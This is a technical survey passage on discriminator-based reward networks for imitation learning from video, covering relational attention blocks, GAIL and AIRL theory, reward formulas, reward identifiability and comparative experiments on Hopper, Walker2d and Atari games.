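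The block can therefore relate a forward swing on the left to a backward swing on the right, as in the example above. It cannot weight the right foot three frames ago differently from the same place now. Some filters may keep information from different frames in different channels, but a single weight multiplies all the channels of a value.

Wang and colleagues kept a separate time axis in their video classifiers. With 4 time steps and a 14×14 map, a block has 784 positions and can link a ball in an early frame directly to the same ball in a later one. They tested this on Kinetics, which has about 246,000 training videos of 400 human actions. Accuracy was 71.8% without blocks, 72.9% with five blocks that compared positions only within a frame, 73.1% with blocks that compared them only across time, and 73.8% with both. In Relational Mimic, the same approach would increase the number of positions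 from 100 to 400 for a stack of four frames, and the number of weights from 10,000 to 160,000.

A discriminator can compare time steps without attention. In *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021), the convolutional part of the discriminator encodes the observations, and a second network scores the encodings from several time steps together. The score can therefore reflect, for instance, whether an agent is getting closer to a target.

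### Where the block comes from

The oldest ancestor is non-local means, a 2005 method for removing noise from photographs. It replaces each pixel with an average over the whole image, in which pixels with similar surroundings count for more. Wang and colleagues turned this into a general layer,

$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,g(x_j),$$

where $f$ scores a pair of positions, $g$ transforms the features and $C$ normalises the result. Self-attention is the case in which $f$ is the exponential of a dot product between query and key, and $C$ is the sum of those scores.

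Wang and colleagues tried four versions of $f$, two of them without a softmax, and got between 72.5% and 72.9% on Kinetics with a single block. The improvement therefore seems to come from connecting distant positions, whatever formula sets the weights. Ordinary residual blocks in the same places did not raise accuracy, so the extra layers alone do not explain it. In preliminary experiments for Relational Mimic, Blondé and colleagues saw a slight drop in performance when they used plain dot products instead of exponentials.

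The word "relational" has a different origin. The relation networks of Santoro and colleagues feed every pair of positions through the same small network $g$, add up the results and pass the sum to another network $f$:

$$f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i,o_j)\Big).$$

CLEVR is a test with questions about pictures of simple solid objects, such as whether two are the same size. A relation network answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 68.5% for the best earlier model trained on the same images and questions. Santoro and colleagues raised that earlier model's score to 76.6% by tuning it. A relational block is more limited than a relation network in how it describes the relation between two positions, because it computes a single weight for each pair instead of a vector.

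*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) added self-attention to reinforcement learning agents. The name comes from a branch of reinforcement learning, then about twenty years old, that described states with logical statements such as above(S, A, B), meaning "block A is above block B in state S". The paper's agents learned from images, without such statements. In Box-World, a puzzle in which coloured keys open boxes that hold further keys, agents with attention solved more than 98% of levels and convolutional agents solved less than 75%. On levels that required opening six boxes, more than either had seen in training, agents with attention solved over 88% and convolutional agents solved 5%.

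The advantage of attention depended heavily on the task. In six of seven small games based on StarCraft II, the agent without attention scored within about 5% of the agent with attention, and in one of the seven, the agent without attention scored higher.

In the same year, Zhang and colleagues added self-attention to both networks of a GAN. Blondé and colleagues modelled their reward network on that work and describe Relational Mimic as a bridge between it and GAIL.

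### What "relational" does and does not mean

A relational block can weigh pairs of positions, but it does not ensure that each position corresponds to an object. Santoro and colleagues say that an "object" in their network may be a piece of background, a texture or several physical things. In Relational Mimic, a leg can extend over several positions of the 10×10 map, and one position can include parts of both legs.

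The equation also contains no coordinates. Shuffling the positions of a map would only shuffle the outputs in the same way, so the block alone cannot distinguish "left of" from "right of". Santoro and colleagues add the x and y coordinates of each position to its features, as do Zambaldi and colleagues. The published layers of Relational Mimic do not include coordinates, so any information about position must come from the surrounding convolutions.

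Attention can learn a relation that matters for a task if the training signal depends on it. Zambaldi and colleagues found that each key in Box-World gave most of its attention weight to the locks it could open. Since a key and its lock have the same colour, the network might only have matched colours, so they repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours and found the same pattern. But those agents earned their reward from the game and could not win without using the right key, whereas a discriminator's loss depends only on telling the expert from the agent.

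A discriminator can also learn a relation without attention. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained one on images of a small grid paired with instructions such as "put a red circle north of a blue square". The expert examples showed completed goals, and the agent received a reward of 1 whenever the discriminator's output exceeded 0.5. With a reward network made of convolutional modules, the agent completed 99.5% of the tasks.

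The relation was easier to learn in this experiment because "north of" meant directly above, which a small convolution can detect, and because the modules followed the grammar of the instruction. More important for the reward, the goal images for one instruction differed in almost everything except the relation, so few other cues could separate them from the agent's images. The best results needed more than 100,000 such examples, and with 8,000 the agent succeeded only 60% of the time. Eight videos of one walker, by contrast, have much in common besides the gait, so a discriminator could rely on those other cues.

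### Coordination and background patterns

For a walking task, a relational block lets the discriminator score coordination directly. It can compare the two feet, or compare a foot with the floor beneath it, which would reveal slipping. A convolutional network without this block may more easily learn to score each limb separately, and its reward could then favour an agent whose legs each move like the expert's but out of step.

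The same arithmetic works for any pair of features. If "floor tile" replaces "foot" in the three-position example, the block detects whether two distant tiles shift together, which may have more to do with the camera than with the walker. The block also makes more spurious features possible. For example, a shadow on the left and a bright patch on the right might each appear in both sets of videos, but together only in the expert's. The combination then distinguishes the expert's videos, and a block makes combinations of distant features easier to learn. The block can also copy a cue from one corner to every position in the map, as it did with the background position in the example, which makes the cue available to later layers everywhere.

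Visualisations offer limited reassurance. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024) applied Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions with the most influence on a network's output, to the discriminators of two imitation methods. On the two tasks shown, the highlighted regions for both discriminators were around the joints of the agent's body. Such a map shows which regions are influential but not what the network computes from them, and it describes only the images tested.

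### Attention in later discriminators

Some later work on imitation from video did well without comparing distant parts of the frame. PatchAIL (2023) uses a discriminator that scores local patches, and it became the standard baseline for visual imitation. This suggests that local evidence is enough to guide an agent on many simulated tasks. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) applied the discriminator to a compact learned encoding of the observations instead of pixels. It matched PatchAIL's final performance across 13 control tasks with much less computing time.

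Attention has become more prominent in discriminators that supply rewards to image generators. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, keeps it frozen, and trains only a small classifier on top. The classifier scores one summary vector for the whole image and a random selection of patch vectors, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two results. The patch scores also reflect the rest of the image, because DINOv2's attention layers mix information across patches.

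In a human evaluation, the generator trained on this reward won 72.4% of aesthetic comparisons with the original model. The reference images came from another image generator, so the reward favoured whatever distinguished that generator's pictures from the trained model's. Mao and colleagues also used this effect to give the generator a particular style, by choosing reference images in that style.

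In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that attention alone does not produce a good reward. They trained discriminators to separate real images from generated ones and used the logit as the reward. They compared a small classifier trained on frozen DINOv2 features, a fully retrained DINOv2, and a network with the same architecture trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch classified 95% of held-out images correctly but gave the worst reward. The frozen features gave the best results in the basic setting.

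All these discriminators had the same kind of attention layers, so the difference must come from what the layers had learned. Beltran-Velez and colleagues warn that a discriminator working directly on images can succeed by finding irrelevant artefacts, and they use pretrained features to restrict it to more meaningful differences. Two details weaken the comparison as evidence about agents. The researchers measured quality in DINOv2's feature space, which favours rewards built on those features. Their generator also follows the gradient of the reward back to the pixels, so it can exploit a discriminator's flaws more directly than an agent in a simulator, which cannot follow that gradient.

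## What theory says the learned reward means

A discriminator's layers, constraints and training data all affect how close it comes to the best possible discriminator. Theoretical work usually ignores these effects and derives what a discriminator would compute with unlimited data and perfect training.

### The best possible discriminator

Let $x$ be the discriminator's input, such as a stack of frames. Let $\rho_E(x)$ be its density in the expert's behaviour, meaning how often it occurs there, and $\rho_\pi(x)$ its density in the agent's. If half the training examples come from each source, the average loss is proportional to

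$$-\int\big[\rho_E(x)\log D(x)+\rho_\pi(x)\log(1-D(x))\big]\,dx.$$

A flexible enough network can choose $D(x)$ separately for each input. The best choice makes the derivative zero, which requires $\rho_E/D=\rho_\pi/(1-D)$, and so

$$D^*(x)=\frac{\rho_E(x)}{\rho_E(x)+\rho_\pi(x)},\qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\log\frac{\rho_E(x)}{\rho_\pi(x)}.$$

The result comes from the original work on GANs, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) apply it to imitation in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The left side of the second equation is the log-odds, which is the network's logit. The logit of a well-trained network therefore estimates the logarithm of the density ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$.

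If the expert visits a state three times as often as the agent, $D^*$ is 3/(3+1) = 0.75. The three common reward formulas turn this into different numbers:

| Expert's visits relative to the agent's | $D^*$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | Log-odds | $\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.10 | −1.39 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Three times | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.10 | −0.29 |

All three formulas rank the states in the same order. They differ in sign, which matters when episodes can end early.

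### A measure of the gap between two behaviours

The density ratio compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's and contains no term for the task, so the learned reward changes as the agent improves. Once the agent matches the expert everywhere, $D^*$ is 0.5 for every input and each reward formula gives a constant.

At that point, a state that is crucial to the task receives no more reward than a trivial one. Earlier in training, the expert's pointless habits, such as a pause before the first step, receive a high reward until the agent copies them.

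This is not a defect for imitation. With the best discriminator, the value of GAIL's objective, ignoring the entropy term, is $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)-\log 4$, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. An agent that reduces it to zero visits each state as often as the expert does, so it earns the same return under any reward that depends only on those states. This supports tracking in the weak sense that the changing reward leads to the right behaviour.

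A reward frozen for reuse reflects the gap between the expert and the old agent when it was frozen, but a new agent starts with mistakes that the old one stopped making long before. Fu and colleagues observed that a reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes rewards from the end of training hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this effect, they also trained the discriminator on agent samples from the previous 20 iterations. In states that neither the expert nor any of those past agents visited, the ratio is 0/0, and the reward depends on how the network extrapolates.

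### Formulas that favour long or short episodes

The reward $-\log(1-D)$ encourages a walker to stay upright, but it can keep an agent from finishing a task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to a goal, where the episode ends. An agent instead returns from the second state to the first once before going to the goal.

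Half of this agent's steps are the move from the first state to the second, a quarter are the step back and a quarter are the step to the goal. The expert's steps divide equally between the first move and the last. The best discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 for the first move, 0 for the step back and 0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3 for the last move, which gives rewards of 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two paths earn:

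- Expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- Agent with the detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The discriminator identifies the step back with certainty, yet the detour still pays.

The reward $\log D$ has the opposite flaw. It is negative at every step, so a walker can improve its return by falling over and ending the episode. The log-odds can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative and again encourage the agent to end the episode quickly.

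The sign of the reward formula can be enough to improve an agent's score, even if the discriminator has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed a discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step gave a reward of 0.69, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The agent used no demonstrations, yet reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything. The same formula failed completely on two tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

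Their remedy gives the end of an episode a learned reward. After the last real step, the agent enters an artificial absorbing state that leads only to itself. One extra input marks this state with a 1, and all other inputs are zero. The discriminator trains on it along with the ordinary states. If its reward is $r_a$, ending the episode adds

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_a=\frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma},$$

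or 99 times $r_a$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data, and falling has a very low log-odds reward. If the expert finishes quickly, the state is more common in the expert's data, and finishing pays. With this change, agents learned the arm tasks from the human demonstrations.

The procedure adds the absorbing state only when an episode truly ended. A video may not show whether the task ended or the camera just stopped, so someone has to label the endings. AIRL as first published leaves absorbing states out of the discriminator's data, so it cannot learn a reward for them, as Gleave and Toyer note. The simplest alternative is to give every episode the same length, which removes the incentive.

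### A search for better formulas

Each common formula corresponds to a particular distance between the two densities, such as the backward Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log-odds. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped the requirement that a formula correspond to a distance and searched for formulas that train better agents.

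They started from four existing formulas, written as short programs, and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new ones. Each candidate supplied the reward for an agent in a miniature version of the game Space Invaders. Its fitness was the Wasserstein distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

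$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,\big(\tanh(\ell)+1\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the log density ratio. For density ratios of one third, one and three, the reward is 0.025, 0.25 and 0.675. A state that the agent visits three times too often thus earns a tenth of the reward for a matched state, compared with about 42% under $-\log(1-D)$. Chirra and colleagues think this is why the formula works: most log ratios during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail to about −2 that they associate with near-random behaviour, and the new formula gives that tail almost nothing.

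On the game used for the search, the new formula reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5% compared with GAIL's formula, the best of the four starting points. It also did better on most measures in simulated control tasks and other small games. But its advantage depended on how the discriminator was regularised. Across three games, the new formula scored 0.80 with spectral normalisation while GAIL's scored 0.32, but without regularisation GAIL's scored 0.85 and the new formula 0.80.

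The new formula has no convergence guarantee, because it does not correspond to a valid divergence of the usual kind. It is also always positive, and the search took place on a game where staying alive matters, so part of its success may come from the same survival bonus that helped on Hopper. The two starting formulas that give mostly negative rewards did poorly on these games, probably because their agents ended episodes early.

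### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Better formulas cannot overcome a more basic limit: an expert's behaviour does not determine the reward behind it. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. If the first state is fixed and the last has zero potential, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Adding these terms is called potential shaping, and the result is called a shaped reward.

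Fu and colleagues give an example with no discounting. From a start state S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B, and both then lead back to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A shaped version gives +1 for action $a$, −1 for action $b$, and 0 for returning to S. Under either reward, the agent always chooses $a$. If the actions are swapped so that $a$ leads to B, an agent following the shaped reward still chooses $a$ and receives a true reward of −1 on every round.

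Most results on this ambiguity assume a soft-optimal expert, which chooses actions with some randomness but chooses better ones more often. Its policy is $\pi_E(a|s)=\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including a bonus for randomness, and $V(s)$ is the value of the state before the expert chooses an action. The difference $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the advantage of the action.

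 *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that is consistent with such a policy:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)+\nu(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')].$$

The function $\nu$ is arbitrary, and each choice of it yields exactly one reward. In a task with 1,000 states, even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy therefore leaves 1,000 values of $\nu$ undetermined.

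Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, so more demonstrations may not identify a single reward. Gleave and Toyer add that with finite data, rewards can also differ in states the demonstrations never reached, and those differences can change the best policy.

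Adding a second expert in a different environment can help identify the reward. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two experts who pursue the same reward in suitably different environments can determine it up to a constant, which no amount of observation can remove. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a reward learned from two sufficiently different experts can work under any dynamics, while one learned from a single expert supports only small changes in dynamics. The standard set of videos shows one expert in one environment, so it provides less information about the reward.

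### What AIRL recovers

AIRL's discriminator has a special form that prevents its reward term from becoming constant when imitation succeeds:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}.$$

The program can calculate the agent's own action probability, $\pi(a|s)$, so only $f$ needs training. The agent's reward is the log-odds, $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$. The sum of this reward over an episode is the return under $f$ plus a bonus for randomness.

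When the agent matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 and the log-odds are zero, as in GAIL. But this now requires $e^{f}=\pi_E(a|s)$, so

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)=A(s,a).$$

If the expert chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10%, $f$ is −0.11 for the first and −2.30 for the second, so it still shows which action the expert prefers. However, the advantage is itself a shaped reward. It depends on each action's consequences in the training environment, so it can fail when those consequences change, as in the example with A and B.

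Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, so that $h$ could absorb the shaping. With deterministic dynamics and a true reward $r(s)$ that depends only on the state, the advantage is $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. This has the same form as $f$, which suggests that $g$ equals $r$ and $h$ equals $V$, each up to a constant. The proof also requires training to reach the global optimum and the dynamics to be decomposable.

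Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If $u$ is linked to $v$ and $v$ to $w$, then $u$ is also linked to $w$. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Gleave and Toyer give a checkerboard as a counterexample. If every move goes to an adjacent square, white squares lead only to black ones and black squares only to white ones, so no white square is linked to a black one. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 1 on black ones would leave behaviour unchanged, because the agent has to alternate between the colours. If the agent could also stand still, it might stay on a white square forever under the altered reward.

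Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard walking tasks or Atari games satisfy it. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the condition overly restrictive and hard to verify. It proposes a condition based on the rank of the transition matrix instead, and argues that this one holds naturally in large state spaces. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that some decomposable environments fail the rank condition, and that AIRL does not recover the reward in those environments.

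One reason links may not be enough is that transitions can be random. If every action leads to $u$ or $v$ with equal probability, the two states are linked, but the expert's choices give no evidence of which is better. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an exact condition that covers this case. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones whose expected next value, in each state, is the same for every available action.

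### Frames in place of states

AIRL's guarantee does not apply to ordinary video, because the discriminator needs $\pi(a|s)$ for the expert's examples as well as the agent's, and a video does not record the expert's actions.

Even when the actions are known, images violate the conditions. A single frame does not show velocity, so a reward for speed is not a function of the input, and the next frame cannot be predicted from the current frame and action. Stacking frames restores the velocity but prevents links between some stacks. With two-frame stacks, $(x_1,x_2)$ can lead only to stacks that begin with $x_2$, so two stacks can share a predecessor only if they have the same older frame. No chain of links can therefore connect stacks with different older frames, and the same argument applies to longer stacks.

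$g$ can therefore contain shaping even though it receives only one "state", because that state includes both frames. It can include $\gamma c(x_2)-c(x_1)$ for any function $c$ of a single frame. If $c$ measures how upright a figure looks, $g$ partly rewards the figure for getting up rather than for being upright.

Some facts are not visible in any stack of frames, such as whether a closed gripper holds a small object. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) proves that the divergence between two agents' images is never larger than the divergence between their underlying states. Two agents can therefore produce identical images but achieve different results.

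A guarantee about behaviour is possible if the discriminator compares summaries of the frame history that contain everything the history reveals about the true state. For any reward $R$ that depends on successive states, *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* bounds the difference in return between expert and agent by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

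where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of the reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of successive summaries. A distance of 0.01 limits the difference to 2% of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible return. The bound concerns the agent's behaviour and does not require the learned reward to resemble $R$.

### Few videos and many pixels

These results all assume exact densities, but a discriminator trains on samples. Two videos almost never contain the same stack, because even a slight change of pose alters some pixels. When the expert and agent samples share no stacks, the best discriminator for those samples outputs 1 on every expert stack and 0 on every agent stack, however well the agent performs.

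Even a weighted sum of the 28,224 values in a four-frame stack can divide up to 28,225 stacks into any two groups, provided that the stacks have no special alignment. Eight videos of 1,000 steps each and the same amount of agent data make only 16,000 stacks. Real frames share a background and resemble their neighbours, which makes the division harder, but a convolutional network is far more flexible than a weighted sum.

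Cai, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation Learning from Pixel-Level Demonstrations by HashReward*, describe a trade-off: a discriminator should reject behaviour that clearly differs from the expert's but still reward behaviour that comes close. They compress the images into short codes and prove a bound on the distance between the agent's and the expert's true behaviour, as measured by the best discriminator on the original images. With high probability, it is at most the sum of:

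- the distortion that the compression causes in this distance;
- the shortfall of the trained discriminator compared with the best one on the compressed data;
- the distance from the demonstrations that remains after training;
- a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations;
- a second sampling error that shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but grows with the overall magnitude of the compressed data and the complexity of the discriminator.

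Compression therefore helps by reducing the last term and hurts if it erases differences that matter.

The bound is more useful as a guide to design than as a numerical guarantee. It applies only if the number of demonstrations is at least three times the product of the data's magnitude and the discriminator's complexity. For the eight videos above, with typical pixel values around 0.5 and no compression, the magnitude is about 7,500, so the number of demonstrations must be at least 22,500 times the complexity. The proof also assumes reversible compression, which short codes cannot fully achieve.

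Stronger results exist for simpler rewards, those that are weighted sums of fixed features, which may come from a pretrained network. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, so ten times as many demonstrations reduce it to about a tenth. Their error measure gives little importance to errors that barely affect behaviour, so the result does not remove the ambiguity from shaping. The result is a reason to prefer pretrained features over a discriminator that learns its own features from a few videos.

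### Pretraining with a shaped reward

Shaping makes the true reward impossible to recover, but it also means that recovering it is often unnecessary. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to explain why earlier experiments found little benefit in starting adversarial imitation from a cloned policy. Starting this way should reduce the practice needed, but in those experiments the policy deteriorated soon after adversarial training began.

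The analysis divides the shortfall in the agent's return into several parts, including one from the initial policy and one from the initial reward. Behavioral cloning reduces the first, but a random initial reward does not reduce the second. To reduce the second, the initial reward only has to give the right difference between the expert's return and the agent's. A shaped reward gives exactly the right difference, because the potential at the start of the episode adds the same amount to both returns.

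Behavioural cloning supplies an estimate of such a reward. For a soft-optimal expert, $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ is a shaped version of the true reward and the same quantity that $f$ approaches in AIRL. Xu and colleagues therefore clone the expert once and use the clone as the initial policy and its log-probabilities as the initial reward. They prove that the error from the initial reward shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The bound also contains a factor for how much more often the clone visits any state than the expert does, so it is weak if the clone drifts far from the expert's path.

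On eight simulated control tasks, the method learned at least as fast as earlier ones, and on several it needed far less practice to come close to the expert. Pretraining only the policy helped little. The proofs cover only finite tables of states and actions, and the experiments used body measurements instead of images. The method also requires the expert's actions. With video alone, an inverse dynamics model would have to infer them, and its mistakes would become part of the initial reward.

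## Comparisons by the agent's final score

In most papers, researchers judge a new reward network by the agents it trains. They train one group with the new network and another with an older one, keep the rest of the system the same, and compare the two groups' true returns. They often rescale the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. They usually also compare against behavioural cloning, although it receives the expert's actions and agents that learn from video do not.

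The true return is an independent check on the reward network, but it also depends on the policy network, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the amount of practice. A difference in returns is evidence about the reward network only if the experiment holds those three factors fixed.

### Relational Mimic on two simulated figures

Blondé and colleagues ran such a comparison on the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They trained an expert in each environment for 10 million steps on exact body states and recorded eight of its episodes as video. The agents then had to learn from images alone.

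Four configurations differed only in which of three networks contained relational blocks: the reward network, the policy network and the value network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state. Each configuration ran with the same ten random seeds. The baseline, which has no relational blocks, closely follows GAIfO. Torabi and colleagues had tested image-based GAIfO only on tasks simpler than Walker2d, so there was no earlier result to indicate how well the baseline should do on Walker2d.

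| Networks with relational blocks | Walker2d with 4 frames | Hopper, change with 8 frames | Walker2d, change with 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Did not take off | −7% | −7% |
| Reward | Learned | +21% | −45% |
| Reward and value | Learned | +21% | +11% |
| Reward, value and policy | Learned | +21% | No figure given |

With four frames, the three configurations with relational blocks in the reward network did about equally well on Walker2d, while the baseline made no real progress. This is the most direct evidence that the blocks help a reward network for video.

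Eight frames contain more motion than four, and on Hopper all three relational configurations had higher returns with eight. On Walker2d, switching from four frames to eight lowered the return by 45% when only the reward network had relational blocks, though it stayed well above the baseline. The return rose by 11% when the value network had them too. Since these two configurations had similar returns with four frames, adding blocks to the value network roughly doubled the return with eight (1.11 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 2).

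Blondé and colleagues conclude that the relational blocks matter most in the reward network. Their experiment cannot fully establish this, because they tested only four of the eight ways to place blocks in the three networks, and every configuration with blocks in the policy or value network also had them in the reward network. An agent with a plain reward network and relational blocks elsewhere might also have learned to walk.

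One of their other experiments suggests otherwise. When they trained agents on the true reward, adding blocks to both the policy and value networks raised the return by only about 10%. The claim is therefore plausible for four frames but less certain for eight, given how much the value network mattered.

The scores also include credit for staying upright. Both environments add a point to the true reward for every step until the figure falls, which ends the episode. The always-positive reward $-\log(1-D)$ also encourages staying upright, as the earlier Hopper test with a fixed discriminator showed. All four configurations used this formula, so it probably contributed to every score but cannot by itself explain the gap on Walker2d.

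Blondé and colleagues also say in their conclusion that the method "shows resilience to periodic limb obstruction" and to misaligned video demonstrations. The posted paper contains no experiment that tests either claim.

### Catcher and Enduro

In video games, agents with learned rewards performed far worse than agents trained on the game's own score. Tucker and colleagues noted in 2018 that agents trained on the score beat people on 70% of Atari games, while no inverse reinforcement learning algorithm had reached human level on them. They tested CNN-AIRL on two games, using eight episodes per game from an expert trained on the true score.

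In Catcher, the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss. The first version of CNN-AIRL trained its discriminator on one run of agent data at a time, and its agent scored some points. When the discriminator trained on several runs at a time, the agent came close to the expert's score. Scores varied widely in every version.

Enduro is a racing game with collisions, curves, and colours that change over time. Here the first version scored zero, as did a random policy. The versions with more discriminator data scored some points, while the expert scored over 400. Their agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road but kept colliding with other cars.

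The expert was also trained with PPO, so PPO can learn the game from a good reward. The shortfall probably comes from the learned reward, or from how much it changed during training. Speed and position on the road are visible in nearly every frame, but a near miss takes up only a few frames and a small part of the screen. A discriminator could separate most expert frames from the agent's without learning to detect near misses.

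Tucker and colleagues also tried giving the discriminator a short code for each frame instead of the pixels. The code came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Ordinary autoencoders often lost small objects such as the ball in Pong, because a few wrong pixels hardly affect the reconstruction error. Their autoencoder assigns each pixel to one of a small number of classes, each with its own typical shade, which preserved the ball much better.

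The codes also reduced overfitting. On Enduro, discriminators that used codes misclassified fewer frames from new expert episodes as the agent's. A discriminator that used codes and trained on 1,024 frames made fewer of these errors than one that used pixels and trained on over 16,000.

The amount of data had a larger effect on the agents' scores than the codes did. If overfitting were the main problem, the codes should have had the larger effect. On Catcher, the codes reduced overfitting when data were scarce but did not improve the score. A discriminator can thus generalise better to the expert's new episodes without training a better agent. Tucker and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset has further benefits that the overfitting test does not measure.

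### A discriminator with 128 parameters

A reward network can also be very small. In *Visual Imitation with a Minimal Adversary*, Reed, Aytar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using videos and a discriminator with as few as 128 parameters. By comparison, two filters in the first layer of Relational Mimic's reward network have 130 parameters in total.

The agent learned to stack the blocks when trained with both a reward learned from the videos and a sparse task reward, which is zero until the task is complete. Agents trained with only the sparse reward failed to learn the task. In some cases, the agent learned it from the video-based reward alone.

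The figure of 128 parameters counts only the discriminator, which was trained on the labels "expert" and "agent". The discriminator worked on features that another network had already extracted from the images, so the whole path from pixels to reward was much larger.

A weighted sum with 128 parameters can fit arbitrary labels for only about 128 examples, which limits memorisation. It also cannot use visual differences that the features leave out. But if the features include background brightness, a single weight is enough to reward it.

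Several later systems also prevent the discriminator's training from changing the features it uses. LAIfO, the method in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, trains its image encoder together with the networks that estimate future reward, and blocks the discriminator's gradient from reaching the encoder. This is meant to produce an encoding that contains the information needed to predict returns and favours neither side of the adversarial game.

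Comparisons between methods also show the danger of too strong a discriminator. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) attributes the poor results of a rival method, IQ-MPC, on some robot tasks to an "overly powerful discriminator". A larger reward network is therefore not automatically better. Relational Mimic's blocks helped because they made a useful comparison easier to learn, and the small discriminator worked because most of the visual processing was already done in producing its input features.

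### Half a million agents

Most of these comparisons change one part of a system and keep the other settings fixed at values that may suit one version better than another. Orsini and colleagues instead varied dozens of settings at once, at random. For each option, such as a particular reward formula, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. A researcher who tries 13 random configurations with that option has about an even chance of reaching that score at least once.

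Orsini and colleagues tested agents on five tasks with simulated walkers and runners and three with a robot hand (turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail). Each agent had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept. All the networks received body states instead of images, so the study does not test convolutions, frame stacks or relational blocks. Each agent's score was its true return averaged over ten evaluations during training, so it is not strictly a final score and favours agents that learn quickly.

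A discriminator with a single hidden layer did best on every task. The width of that layer mattered little, though narrower layers did better with human demonstrations. These results fit the block-stacking result, since body states, like good features, already describe the scene compactly. They are weaker evidence about networks that take pixels as input and must first locate the limbs.

Demonstrations without actions worked almost as well as those with actions, which is encouraging for learning from video. With human demonstrations of the door task, ignoring the expert's actions even improved the result.

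Rescaling each input to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one often changed the score more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm did. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Papers often pass over this detail, but a difference between two papers' scores may come from it rather than from the reward network.

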